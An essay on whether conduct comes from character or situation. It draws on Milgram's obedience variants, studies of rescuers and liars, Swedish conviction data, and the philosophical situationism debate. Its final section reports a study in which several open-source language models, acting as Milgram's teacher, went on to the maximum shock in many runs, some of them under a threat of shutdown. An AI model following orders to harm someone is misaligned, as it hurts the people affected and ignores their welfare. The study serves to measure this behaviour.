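Some of those 890 might have helped if anyone had come to them. Varese and Yaish's working paper *Altruism* reanalysed the Oliners' data and found that people usually became rescuers after a direct request, and that they helped people they knew or people sent by a trusted go-between. The published version, *The importance of being asked* (2000), adds that few of those who were asked refused. The psychologist Eva Fogelman likewise found that most rescuers did not begin on their own initiative. In Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self* she describes how a person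 might start by smuggling food into a ghetto and end up sheltering someone for years. Milgram's shocks also rose in small steps, so gradual commitment can lead people to take great risks for a stranger as well as to hurt one.

Fulbrook, in *Society and Survival During the Holocaust*, a lecture from May 2026, argues that local power structures and a sense of community shaped how non-Jews responded to persecution. Yet some people helped with very little prompting. *The Rescue of Jews by Non-Jews* describes a couple named Broniak who lived beside the railway to Treblinka and built a hiding place in their Warsaw flat before they knew any Jews. Mr Broniak then befriended a Jewish labourer at a nearby station and invited him to use it, and the man survived there until liberation. Midlarsky and colleagues describe an 11-year-old girl, the daughter of antisemites, who hid and fed a young man for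 two years, often giving up her own food.

Varese and Yaish's finding leaves unclear how much being asked influenced people's decision to help. People in hiding had good reason to approach only those who seemed likely to agree, and Varese and Yaish think that rescuers had signalled their willingness beforehand. If so, the low refusal rate partly reflects how well people in hiding chose whom to ask. Separating the effect of the request from the effect of this choice would require a record of the requests that failed. But people who refused had reason to forget it, and many of those they turned away did not survive to report it.

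## How much of bad conduct comes from the situation and how much from the person

Rescuers in occupied Europe differed sharply in character from their neighbours, yet most of them began helping only after somebody asked them to. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists argued fiercely about what percentages of conduct to attribute to the person and to the situation. There is no single answer, because the shares depend on which people and situations a researcher compares, and Milgram's data show how much they can vary.

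### Milgram's versions as percentages

The version of Milgram's experiment that people took part in accounts for about 21% of the variance in whether they obeyed to the end. This estimate covers the 740 participants in 21 comparable versions, each scored 1 for going to 450 volts and 0 for stopping earlier. The average score is 0.436, and the squared differences between each person's score and that average add up to 182.0, which measures how much people differed altogether. Replacing each person's score with the obedience rate for their version, such as 0.625 for the standard one, gives a total of 41.9, which measures how much the versions differed from one another. Dividing 41.9 by 182.0 gives 23%. The share falls to about 21% after allowing for the small differences that chance would produce between groups of 20 or 40 people even if the versions had no effect.

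Differences between versions of the experiment account for only 23% of the variance in obedience, even though the obedience rate ranged from 2.5% in one version to 92.5% in another. The other 77% comes from differences within versions, because in most of them some people went to the end and others stopped. A change of circumstances can therefore greatly change the average and still leave most of the variance unexplained.

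The 23% also depends on which versions Milgram happened to run. Comparing them two at a time, with the counts that Haslam and colleagues took from his data sheets, gives almost any answer:

| Two versions compared | Went to 450 volts | r | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner pounded on the wall, or mentioned heart trouble | 26 and 26 of 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Learner cried out next door, or participant held his hand to the shock plate | 25 and 12 of 40 | 0.33 | 11% |
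| Learner cried out next door, or two fellow teachers also refused | 25 and 4 of 40 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Someone else pressed the switch, or participant chose the level freely | 37 and 1 of 40 | 0.90 | 81% |

Someone could pick the first row to argue that situations hardly matter, or the last row to argue that they decide nearly everything. Each calculation is correct for the two versions it compares. Estimating how much situations matter in general would require a fair sample of the situations people face, and nobody has one.

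Thomas Blass, a psychologist who spent much of his career on Milgram's obedience studies, argued that people must differ in how readily they obey, because the same situation leads some to obey and others to refuse. *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*, a Scientific American article that quotes him, gives the example of Jan Rensaleer, a Dutch immigrant. When the experimenter told him at 255 volts that he had no choice, he answered "I do have a choice" and refused to go on.

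Rensaleer's answer certainly sounds like evidence of character, but Milgram tested each person only once, so his data can't separate lasting differences between people from the effects of mood, disbelief in the shocks or extra pressure from the experimenter. Blass's argument is weaker than it seems, because the same split between obeying and refusing would appear if everybody were alike and each person had a 62.5% chance of obeying on any given day.

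### The argument among psychologists

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May repeatedly tested the same thousands of American schoolchildren, giving them chances to cheat on tests and in games, to lie, and to take money. They published the results in 1928. The correlation between a child's honesty in any two of these situations was about 0.20, so a child who copied answers in class was only slightly more likely than others to keep money that wasn't his.

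Forty years later Walter Mischel made the same point about personality as a whole. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968) he reviewed attempts to predict people's behavior from trait questionnaires or from their behavior in other situations, and found that the correlations rarely exceeded about 0.30, a limit that became known as the 0.30 ceiling. A correlation of 0.30 explains 9% of the variance, and many readers concluded that the situation must account for most of the rest.

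The weak correlations between traits and behaviour don't show that situations explain the rest, since the rest also includes chance and measurement error. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments on situations into correlations, so that they could be compared with those for traits. In the seizure experiment, the correlation between the number of listeners and helping was -0.38. Haste had about the same effect on the seminarians, and the effects calculated from Milgram's experiments were close to 0.40. Situations in the best-known experiments in social psychology therefore predicted behaviour only slightly better than Mischel's ceiling for traits.

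Funder and Ozer showed that critics had judged traits by a harsher standard than situations, but Funder and Ozer's own comparison is not quite fair either. Experimenters design their situations to have an effect, as Milgram did with his pilot studies, while personality researchers usually don't select people with extreme traits. If they had compared only very honest and very dishonest people, their correlations would have been much higher. Correlations from small famous studies, by contrast, tend to shrink when others repeat them.

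An r of 0.30 is also stronger than the 9% figure suggests. In the earlier example of an honesty questionnaire, 65% of the high scorers would behave honestly, compared with 35% of the low scorers.

In 1973 Kenneth Bowers collected 11 studies that had measured the same people in several situations. On average, differences between people accounted for about 13% of the variance and differences between situations for about 10%. Another 21% came from the interaction of the two, meaning that different people responded differently to the same change in situation.

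Suppose one clerk pads his expense claims but would never cheat his friends at cards, while another does the opposite. On average, the two clerks are equally dishonest and the two temptations are equally strong, so all the variation in their conduct comes from the interaction between person and situation. Yet anyone who knew both men well could predict what each would do. The large interaction in Bowers's studies suggests that much of character consists of such patterns, which a general score for honesty would miss.

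Bowers's percentages have the same limitation as Milgram's 23%, since they depend on the people and situations in those 11 studies. But his results made it hard to keep claiming that situations were the main cause of behaviour and traits a minor one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), people who lived through the dispute remembered it as "traumatic" and "warfare". Many psychologists had abandoned the strong situationist position by the 1980s, and very few would defend it today.

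### One act and the average of many

The two sides kept talking past each other partly because a single act is a poor measure of a person. Epstein, a personality psychologist, argued in 1980 that single acts are too unreliable and too narrow to measure a trait, and that researchers should average over many occasions or situations. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* explains that a person will be a little more assertive than usual on some days and a little less on others, and that these variations tend to cancel out.

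The correlation between Hartshorne and May's honesty tests was 0.20, but if researchers averaged ten acts for each child and then ten different acts for the same child, the two averages would have a correlation of about 0.71. This assumes that each act is the sum of a lasting part, which the person brings to every occasion, and a passing part, which differs each time. A correlation of 0.20 then means that the lasting part makes up 20% of the variance and the passing part 80%. Averaging ten acts leaves the variance of the lasting part unchanged and cuts that of the passing part to a tenth, or 8% of the original variance. The lasting part is then 20 out of 28, or 71%, of the variance in the averages, which is also the correlation between them. In general, if any two acts have a correlation of r, two averages of k acts each have a correlation of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

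| Acts averaged for each child | Correlation with another such average | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The middle column is evidence for traits. A correlation of 0.20 is enough to make children's long-run honesty highly predictable, although it had seemed to prove that honesty was not a trait. People who know someone well have usually watched hundreds of their acts, which may be why character seems obvious in daily life but hard to see in experiments.

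In the last column, the correlation between the average and one new act could never exceed 0.45 (the square root of 0.20), or 20% of the variance, however many acts researchers averaged. Averaging can show who is generally honest, but it is much less useful for predicting whether that person will cheat on a particular afternoon. Taking part in a massacre, or walking away from one, often consists of a few acts on one day, so the last column is more relevant to the gravest conduct.

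The calculation assumes that every pair of acts is equally closely related and that the passing influences on them are independent. The 0.20 comes from children's petty cheating, and the figure for adults under orders to hurt somebody could be higher or lower.

In one method of studying personality, participants carry a device for a few weeks and rate, several times a day, how well words for traits such as agreeableness or conscientiousness describe what they are doing at that moment. William Fleeson, who developed the approach, argued in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that each side of the debate was right about something different. The typical person's behaviour varies a great deal from moment to moment, and traits predict it poorly at any one time. Over long stretches, the person's average behaviour is very stable, and traits predict it very well. A conscientious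 man, for example, is still often careless, but less often than other people.

### Which people lie

Economists study lying with untraceable coin tosses and die rolls, which can also show whether liars have anything in common. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) combined the raw data from 16 such studies, with 5,002 answers. Participants usually got five euros for reporting a win.

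Some people who report winning really did win, and counting them with the liars blurs any link between lying and personality. Researchers can correct for this because they know the chance of winning. In one study, 200 people had a 25% chance of winning and 45% said they had won. Subtracting the 25% expected to win leaves 20%, and dividing that by the 75% expected to lose gives about 27% willing to lie. Across all 16 studies, the estimate was 26%, with a plausible range of 19% to 34%. Earlier analyses that didn't make this correction understated the link between personality and lying.

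*Honesty-Humility* was the only good predictor of lying among the broad personality traits. It is one of six dimensions in a widely used personality model and covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. An estimated 38% of people who scored one standard deviation below average (lower than about 84% of people) were prepared to lie, compared with 15% of those who scored one standard deviation above. At two standard deviations below and above, the figures were 54% and 8.5%.

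The correlation is only about 0.27, or 7% of the variance, which is under Mischel's ceiling. Yet low scorers were more than twice as likely to lie as high scorers. Still, nearly half of the very lowest scorers would tell the truth, and about one in 12 of the very highest would lie.

Modesty and indifference to luxury predicted lying about as well as the questions on fairness did, although the questionnaire had only two or three questions on each. This suggests that the link isn't just a result of asking about dishonesty directly, as the questionnaire does when it asks whether people would steal a million dollars if they could be sure of never being caught. The link was also no weaker in the half of the studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the temptation, so it probably doesn't come from people feeling bound to act in line with their answers.

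Other traits added almost nothing. People who scored as agreeable on one common questionnaire lied a little less, but the difference disappeared once Heck and colleagues took Honesty-Humility into account. They had also expected low Honesty-Humility to increase lying most in people who were careless about rules or had little fear of consequences, but they found no sign of either effect. Men and women lied equally often. Older people lied less, and the odds of lying fell by about 14% for every ten years of age.

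The University of Marburg's *New publication* (2024) summarises a later paper by three members of the same team, which examined many more traits. Narcissism, manipulativeness, psychopathy and sadism were all associated with dishonesty, almost entirely because of a shared core that the team calls the dark factor of personality. Honesty-Humility predicted lying better than any measure of agreeableness did.

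These studies tested most people once, so they couldn't show whether the same people lie each time. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025) tested 1,916 people three times, up to three years apart. The tasks varied, and the reward was sometimes money and sometimes escape from tedious work. Using a new statistical model to separate lies from lucky wins, the team found that lying was strongly consistent in most comparisons. The personality traits Honesty-Humility and the dark factor were related both to lying and to how consistently people lied.

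This seems to contradict Hartshorne and May, but the two studies compared different things. The schoolchildren faced very different temptations, whereas Thielmann and colleagues deliberately kept the structure the same, so that each time a person could gain by making a false claim that nobody could trace. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Thielmann thinks this is the proper test of consistency, but warns that "there is no such thing as a perfect prediction" and urges care in generalising from one situation to another.

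The study is the best evidence so far that a tendency to lie lasts for years, and it contradicts the view that dishonesty depends only on the occasion. But all three tests involved a small, safe, anonymous lie with no visible victim, so they provide little evidence about what the same people would do if a superior ordered them to harm someone.

### Which people obey

Milgram suspected that obedience had "a complex personality basis" but admitted that he hadn't found it. He and Alan Elms had looked for it among participants from his first four experiments. Those who had gone to 450 volts scored higher on a scale of authoritarian attitudes, as most people would guess, but also, more surprisingly, on a scale of social responsibility.

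Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, found something similar among people who had taken part in the French game show. They based their prediction on a remark by Hannah Arendt, the philosopher who reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. Arendt thought Eichmann's attitude towards his family and friends was normal and even desirable, though some historians dispute her picture of him. Bègue and colleagues reasoned that agreeable people dislike upsetting others and conscientious people like to do what is expected of them, so both might find it hard to defy a host.

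Eight months after the show, the team telephoned the participants for what sounded like an unrelated opinion poll, and 66 of them rated themselves on 40 adjectives. More conscientious and more agreeable people had given stronger shocks (r = 0.34 and r = 0.26). Extraversion, anxiety and openness to new ideas were unrelated to shock strength. People who placed themselves further left politically had given weaker shocks (r = 0.32).

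The correlation for conscientiousness is about as large as the effect of moving the learner from the next room to the participant's side, with his hand on the shock plate, but it is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.54, and the interval for agreeableness begins just above zero. Only 16 of the 69 people in the three combined conditions had refused to go on, so the results depend on very few people. The participants also described themselves after the event, and obeying may have changed how they saw themselves. Bègue and colleagues think that unlikely after eight months, because these traits are usually stable.

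Other searches for traits that predict obedience have found less. Grzyb and Dolinski list traits that researchers have tested, among them trust in other people, social intelligence, religiousness, empathy and the need for definite answers. Bègue and colleagues mention links with several of these, but also say that some of the studies were poorly done. In a 2012 experiment in which participants could refuse an unethical request and report it, none of the usual personality measures distinguished those who obeyed from those who didn't. When many teams test many traits on small groups, some traits will appear to matter by chance.

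Even with those doubts, the French result is a useful warning, because people praise agreeableness and conscientiousness in colleagues and neighbours. Agreeable people tend to lie slightly less, but in the game show they gave stronger shocks. Social responsibility was similarly associated with full obedience in Milgram's laboratory, yet rescuers in occupied Europe scored far higher on it than bystanders did. The questionnaires were different, but the contrast makes sense, because a person who takes duties seriously will do more good or more harm depending on who defines the duty.

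Different traits seem to matter when nobody gives orders. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* reports two experiments from 2022 in which participants acted as commanders and freely chose how many real shocks another person should receive. Those who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy ordered more shocks (r = 0.37), as did those with more authoritarian attitudes (r = 0.30). The researchers were exploring many traits at once, so later studies may find weaker correlations. If the findings hold up, a test for callousness would help identify people who do harm of their own accord, but might do little to identify those who do it on instruction.

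### A small share of people and most of the violence

Criminal records are the clearest evidence that some people do far more wrong than others. In *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) used Sweden's conviction register to follow about 2.4 million people up to 2004. The group included everyone born in Sweden from 1958 to 1980 who was living there at age 15.

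| Violent convictions per person | People | Share of the population | Share of all violent convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 2.3 million | 96.1% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 69,300 | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 to 10 | 21,530 | 0.9% | 43.4% |
| 11 or more | 2,812 | 0.1% | 19.8% |

The 1% of people with three or more convictions accounted for 63% of all convictions. Only a tiny part of this concentration would arise by chance. If the 234,383 convictions had been distributed randomly across the population, about 9% of people would have had at least one, and only about 350 people would have had three or more. The actual figures were 3.9% and more than 24,000 people.

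Falk and colleagues compared these repeat offenders with people who had only one or two violent convictions. The odds of being a repeat offender were 2.5 times as high for men, 2.3 times as high for people with a diagnosed personality disorder, and twice as high for those first convicted before they were 19. Of the people with 11 or more convictions, 22% had been diagnosed in hospital with a personality disorder and 60% with alcohol or drug abuse. Among people with no violent convictions, the figures were 0.4% and 1.6%.

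Some of this reflects lasting circumstances rather than disposition. A quarter of the people with 11 or more convictions had a parent with a violent conviction, compared with 3% of people with none. They may have inherited something from that parent, grown up amid violence, or both. Addiction, poverty and friendships with violent people also persist from year to year, and the police may watch known offenders more closely than others. The register also leaves out violence that never led to a conviction, and the researchers excluded sexual offences.

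Even so, it would be unreasonable to explain the Swedish figures mainly by momentary pressures that would lead almost anyone to violence. Most people faced arguments, alcohol and provocation at some point in those three decades, yet 96% were never convicted of a violent crime.

But these figures describe a country at peace, where the law forbids violence and most people disapprove of it. The people who commit violence there are mostly those who are unusually ready to use it. In Reserve Police Battalion 101, where violence was the men's job and refusing meant letting down their comrades, at least 80% of them shot people. Few of those middle-aged dock workers and clerks would have stood out in a peacetime register like Sweden's. In Rwanda, the organisers drew in perhaps one Hutu man in six, though even there a small minority probably did most of the killing.

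## The philosophical dispute over whether stable character exists

Psychologists had mostly stopped arguing about traits and situations by the 1980s. Philosophers took up the argument in the late 1990s, because many of them had been reviving *virtue ethics*, which seemed to depend on whether people have stable traits. This theory, which goes back to Aristotle, makes the question of what sort of person to be central to ethics, and relies on lasting traits such as courage, honesty and compassion. Aristotle called good character "firm and unchangeable" and held that a good person would never act viciously, even in misfortune. If the results of the obedience and helping experiments hold for ordinary people, few of them have this kind of character.

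### The situationist argument

Two American philosophers, Gilbert Harman and John Doris, led the attack on broad character traits. They defended *situationism*, the view that situations explain conduct better than such traits do. A person with a broad trait shows it reliably in very different situations. A temperate person, for example, is moderate in restaurants, at home, with alcohol and with sex. The argument below combines Harman's 1999 paper *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* with Doris's 1998 paper *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*. Its first four steps follow a reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

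1. A person with a broad trait such as compassion shows it reliably wherever the situation calls for it, even when circumstances make that difficult.
2. If most people had broad traits, experiments would find most people acting consistently, and small changes in circumstances would make little difference.
3. Experiments find that small changes make a great difference. Most people don't help if they are a few minutes late, or if someone beside them ignores a scream.
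4. So most people don't have broad traits.
5. Virtue ethics in Aristotle's tradition assumes that people have such traits, differ in them, and act as they do partly because of them.
6. So that kind of virtue ethics relies on a false psychology.

The word "small" in step 3 matters because few people would be surprised that torture breaks people. In *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter of his 2002 book, Doris finds it more disturbing that "seemingly insubstantial situational factors have substantial effects". He imagines Jeff, a greedy property dealer, and Nina, who takes in stray cats. If the phone-booth study is right, Jeff will probably help a stranger pick up her papers after finding a coin, while Nina probably won't help if she hasn't found one.

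These experiments tested each person only once, but comparing groups can still show that people are inconsistent, as it did with the different versions of Milgram's experiment. Judging by the gap in helping rates between the seminarians with time to spare and the late ones, roughly half or more of such students would help when they had time but not when they were late.

The psychologists mostly wanted to know whether the people who are more honest in one situation are also more honest in the next, while Doris asks whether anyone can count on an honest person to be honest. In the earlier example, if the four colleagues rank the same from quietest to loudest in the library and at the party, Ann is the quietest in both places, so she has a trait in the psychologists' sense. But she isn't quiet at the party, so she lacks the kind of trait Doris attacks.

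Doris's claim is therefore compatible with the evidence that people who lie for money tend to do so again years later. Harman's claim that "it may even be the case that there is no such thing as character" is harder to defend. Kupperman's reply, *Indispensability of character* (2001), quotes him as saying that even a person of seemingly ideal character will do "pretty much what anyone else will do in exactly that situation", although Harman went on to qualify this. If it were true without qualification, personality scores would not predict who lies.

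Harman also argued that everyday impressions of character are worthless as evidence. Psychologists had found that observers tend to explain other people's conduct by their character and overlook the circumstances, a habit known as the *fundamental attribution error*. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, replies that there are good reasons to doubt the error pervades ordinary judgments, and that the laboratory results have other explanations. Even if the error is common, it shows only that everyday impressions are poor evidence, which leaves open whether people have characters.

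### Narrow traits and a dinner invitation

Doris thinks people have *local traits*, which are stable but tied to a particular type of situation. A review of *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Henry, who is reliably honest at work but not elsewhere. A person can have both good and bad local traits, so Doris describes personality as fragmented.

Doris's most striking example is Eduard Wirths, a German doctor who secretly kept treating Jewish patients after it became illegal. Wirths later became chief medical officer at Auschwitz, where he ran the selections that sent prisoners to their deaths. When another doctor refused to take part, Wirths reportedly remarked, "Finally, a person with character". Doris picked Wirths for the extreme contrast, so the case shows that such a change is possible but not how common it is.

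Local traits are hard to test because someone has to decide which situations count as the same type. Doris allows that a person might be "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate", helping to pick up dropped papers after finding a dime but not otherwise. With categories that narrow, almost any behaviour could count as consistent. According to the Notre Dame review, Doris never gives a satisfactory account of what a situation is. It is also hard to predict from a local trait how a person will act in unfamiliar circumstances.

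Doris concludes that people should spend less effort on building a character that can resist anything and more on choosing their situations. Suppose a colleague with whom you have been flirting invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. If you trust your character, you accept, sure that nothing will happen. Doris recommends refusing, because it is easier to keep to your values on the phone than at dinner after drinking wine.

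Overconfidence does seem to be a danger. When Milgram asked people how far they would go in his experiment, the average answer was about 150 volts, and nobody expected to go past 300. The lieutenant in Reserve Police Battalion 101 who asked for another assignment the night before Józefów did roughly what Doris advises.

But the lieutenant had been warned, unlike the men who learned of the task at dawn. Doris admits that people may not recognise a dangerous situation when it looks like an ordinary meeting, and that knowing about Milgram's experiment may not help in a different setting. His advice also requires people to think ahead reliably, and haste or flattery could disrupt that disposition too.

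### Traits as ways of seeing and responding

Many defenders of virtue ethics reply that Harman and Doris attacked a crude idea of character. Rachana Kamtekar describes virtues as dispositions to respond appropriately "in judgment, feeling, and action" to one's situation, guided by the ability to deliberate well about how to live. Conduct that looks inconsistent to others may fit a person's own values and plans. A woman who gives generously to relatives but never to strangers may be acting on a settled belief that family comes first. Julia Annas makes a similar objection, and Gopal Sreenivasan doubts that Milgram's experiments or the seminarian study reveal much about compassion. Sreenivasan's *Virtue and its moral psychology* (2025) gives emotion a central role in what makes someone an exemplar of virtue.

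Jonathan Webber argues that a trait is an inclination of a certain strength, which a stronger one can outweigh. Milgram's participants may have felt real compassion, as their trembling suggests, but continued giving shocks because another inclination was stronger. Webber says the situationist argument works only if a trait is a direct link between stimulus and response. Others suggest that a second virtue, such as obedience or trust, outweighed compassion.

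This is a good reply to anyone who says that the obedient participants had no compassion. But it doesn't make them virtuous, since compassion that gives way to a polite request to continue doesn't protect the person in the next room. Doris makes the same point with an imaginary epitaph for a man whose "ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely".

He adds that circumstances can also change what people perceive. Some of the seminarians who were running late apparently failed to notice that the man in the doorway needed help. If so, reliable perception is no easier to find than reliable conduct, although this conclusion depends on one reading of a small study.

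If consistency depends on how each person sees a situation, researchers have to find out how that person sees it. Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book had started the argument among psychologists, later did something like this when he and his colleagues recorded how aggressive children at a summer camp were in several recurring situations, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. Children differed in which situations made them aggressive, and the researchers treated each child's pattern as a stable part of the child's personality. Some virtue ethicists now rely on this model. The Stanford entry points out that Doris could accept most of it, because a stable pattern may be a vice, a mixture, or a set of narrow habits.

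### Rare virtues and common vices

Virtue ethicists most often reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Aristotle wrote that most people "naturally obey fear, not shame". A theory of what people should become can be true even if few people become it, so the situationist argument fails. Doris concedes the logic and says that the experiments can't rule out a few saints or a few monsters.

Doris thinks this reply makes virtue ethics less appealing, however. Virtue ethics was attractive partly because it promised to explain what actual people do and to guide the upbringing of actual children, and it does much less of either if hardly anyone is virtuous. Imitating a perfectly virtuous person can also be dangerous. Doris borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Smith, in which a man with a violent temper loses a game of squash. A perfectly reasonable person would stay and shake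 hands, but this man would hit his opponent if he tried, so he should force a smile and leave. He needs advice that takes account of his weaknesses, and Doris argues that experiments on how situations affect behavior are a good source of it.

The reply that virtue is rare preserves virtue ethics as an account of how people should live, but it concedes that most ordinary people lack stable virtues. It also raises the problem of identifying the few who have them. Acting well in these experiments did not require heroism either, since the late seminarians only had to ask a man whether he was all right.

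Perhaps most people have broad vices rather than broad virtues. Bates and Kleingeld argue in *Virtue, Vice, and Situationism* that Harman and Doris overlooked vices that involve no malice, such as laziness, cowardice and selfishness. A cowardly person might obey an experimenter, ignore a scream when others do, and be kind when kindness carries no risk. Cowardice fits Milgram's results better than cruelty does. Similarly, the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think people badly underestimate how much they fear embarrassment. Selfishness fits the evidence less well, because employees handed a lost wallet wrote to its owner more often when it held more money.

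### Miller's mixed traits

Christian Miller (2023) thinks Aristotle's scheme has too few categories. In its simple form, it sorts people into the virtuous, those who do right despite temptation, those who give in to it, and the vicious. Miller adds *mixed character*. He thinks that most people do have broad traits, which influence them in many kinds of situations, but that each trait combines good and bad dispositions and so is neither a virtue nor a vice.

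A 2014 review of Miller's *Moral Character* describes one of his examples. People who have just been made to feel guilty, for instance about breaking a camera, become more likely to help a stranger who has dropped some candy. The disposition to relieve guilt by helping is broad, because it could operate in a shop, an office or a street, but a compassionate person would help without needing to feel guilty first.

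Doris expects a person's behaviour to change with the type of situation, while Miller expects it to depend on what the situation sets off in them, such as guilt or fear of embarrassment. On Miller's view, someone who knew a person's triggers could make a reasonable guess about how they would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

Miller also holds that a virtue has a threshold. Honesty comes in degrees, and a person below a certain degree isn't honest at all, though personality psychologists rarely draw such a line. A questionnaire can therefore show large differences in honesty among people who all fall below the threshold, and even some of the highest scorers on Honesty-Humility would lie for a few euros.

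The general idea of mixed traits fits well with the evidence on lying and helping, but the list of triggers is less well supported. Mark Alfano, in *A plague on both your houses*, objects that Miller relied on many studies from the 1970s and 1980s with as few as 20 people per group. Researchers could also make the theory fit almost any result unless they name the triggers beforehand.

### After the failed replications

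Neither side has given up. Haldane (2026) still treats enduring traits as central to understanding what people do. In *Agency Trouble*, Mason (2025) suspects that the evidence is less compelling than Doris thinks. In *Virtue ethics and situationism*, Bock (2025) attributes the stalemate partly to the two sides' different ideas of how broad and robust a virtue has to be.

Doris reassessed his case in *Character Trouble*, a 2022 collection. Romero (2025), in *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*, finds two arguments in it. The first rests on Mischel's 0.30 ceiling on trait correlations: "You can't squeeze robust traits out of r≤.3". Romero objects to calling such correlations small or medium. The statistician Jacob Cohen based those labels on his own intuition and urged people to avoid them if possible. He thought a sensitive observer could notice a medium correlation, but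 in experiments, people looking at plotted data badly underestimate correlations between 0.2 and 0.6.

Doris's argument does not depend on the labels. In the earlier example of an honesty questionnaire with an r of 0.30, about a third of the high scorers behaved dishonestly, far short of the reliability Aristotle expected. This counts strongly against broad virtues but only weakly against traits in general.

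The second argument is that character matters less, and situations matter more, than people expect. Romero finds this more persuasive but says that researchers have seldom measured what people expect. Milgram's experiment is an exception, and the gap between expected and actual behavior was huge. People can also expect worse behavior than occurs, as they did with the lost wallets. Romero adds that if published effects in psychology are generally inflated, the effects of situations must be smaller than reported, as must those of traits.

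Doris wrote in *Lack of Character* (2002) that his argument "does not stand or fall with an experiment or two", and that evidence should be able to refute it. Several of his examples have since held up poorly, including the phone-booth study, the Stanford prison study and the newspaper story of the 38 witnesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry responds to the problems with the phone-booth study by citing many other studies that link mood to helping. Milgram's results have held up much better, and so has the finding that each person is less likely to help when others are present.

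Alfano thinks it matters which experiments failed to replicate. The most troubling ones appeared to show that influences such as a smell, or words people had just read, could change their conduct without giving them any reason to act differently. If that were common, people would hardly be responding to reasons at all. Many of these findings have replicated badly or not at all. He cites research on eight features of situations that do affect behaviour, including whether there is a job to do and whether it is possible to deceive someone. They explained 24% to 74% of the variance in behaviour, compared with 3% to 18% for broad traits, though these percentages, like those for Milgram's versions, depend on the situations sampled. All eight features give people reasons to act, good or bad.

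Alfano also criticises virtue ethicists for protecting their theory from any evidence instead of pointing out that the experiments were weak. He is right that the failure of those experiments removes the strangest part of the situationist case. But it doesn't show that ordinary people are more dependable, because a scientist's request is also a reason of a sort, and most people in the standard version of Milgram's experiment followed it to 450 volts.

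### A decent person in an unfamiliar situation

The remaining positions differ on what character is, but they all give reason for caution in predicting what a person will do. Doris says the safest guess is usually that a person will do what most others do in that situation. Miller holds that a decent person's conduct depends on triggers that an observer may not know about. Virtue ethicists who argue that virtue is rare can predict good conduct only from a few people. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* notes that both Doris's and Miller's views cast doubt on everyday judgments of character. Even Seymour Epstein, who defended traits by averaging many acts, admitted that predicting a particular act in a particular situation is "usually hopeless".

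Suppose scores on a decency questionnaire had a correlation of 0.30 with refusing to go on in Milgram's standard version, which is probably generous. Overall, 62.5% of participants went to the end. If the questionnaire split people into equal halves, about 48% of the more decent half would go to the end, compared with 77% of the other half. Someone who knew only that a person was decent would probably have guessed about 1%, the Yale students' estimate for Americans in general. Knowing how people generally behave in this situation would raise that estimate to 62.5%, and taking the person's decency into account as well would lower it only to 48%.

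Predicting more accurately how someone will act under pressure would require better evidence about that person. Aristotle thought that virtue is revealed in the most difficult circumstances, and Doris agrees that good conduct in easy situations is little evidence of virtue. Someone who has already refused a harmful order is more likely to refuse another than someone who has only been kind to colleagues, though a single refusal is still limited evidence.

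## Language models placed in the same situations

To measure how reliably a person refuses harmful orders, researchers would have to give them the same order many times, each time as if it were the first. This is impossible because people remember earlier trials. A *language model*, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, keeps nothing from one run to the next unless someone includes a record of earlier runs in its input. Researchers can therefore put it through the same scene a hundred times and count how often it refuses.

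Researchers have some reason to expect human-like results from language models, because people wrote the text the models learn from. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes research from July 2026 in which models reproduced the deference people show to their superiors. The computer scientist Anvesh Rao Vijjini told the magazine that models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation". But the resemblance is imperfect, because models blend the writing of millions of people and developers then train them further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

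### Eleven models at a shock machine

Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, put 11 open-source models in the role of Milgram's teacher. A simple program with fixed lines played the experimenter and the learner. Each time the learner made a mistake, the model had to press the next of 12 buttons or refuse, and it could add a comment. If it refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times in a session, and then gave up.

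Each model went through 30 runs in each of eight conditions. In half the conditions, the model could reread its own earlier comments, and in the others it saw only a record of presses and refusals. In half the conditions, the program pressed every second button in the model's name. In half the conditions, the experimenter's last prod was a threat to shut the model down instead of Milgram's "You have no other choice". The condition nearest to Milgram's kept the comments and had no threat or automatic presses.

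| Model | Last shock, condition nearest to Milgram's (of 30 runs) | Last shock, all conditions (of 240 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 230 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 202 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 183 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 74 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 11 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

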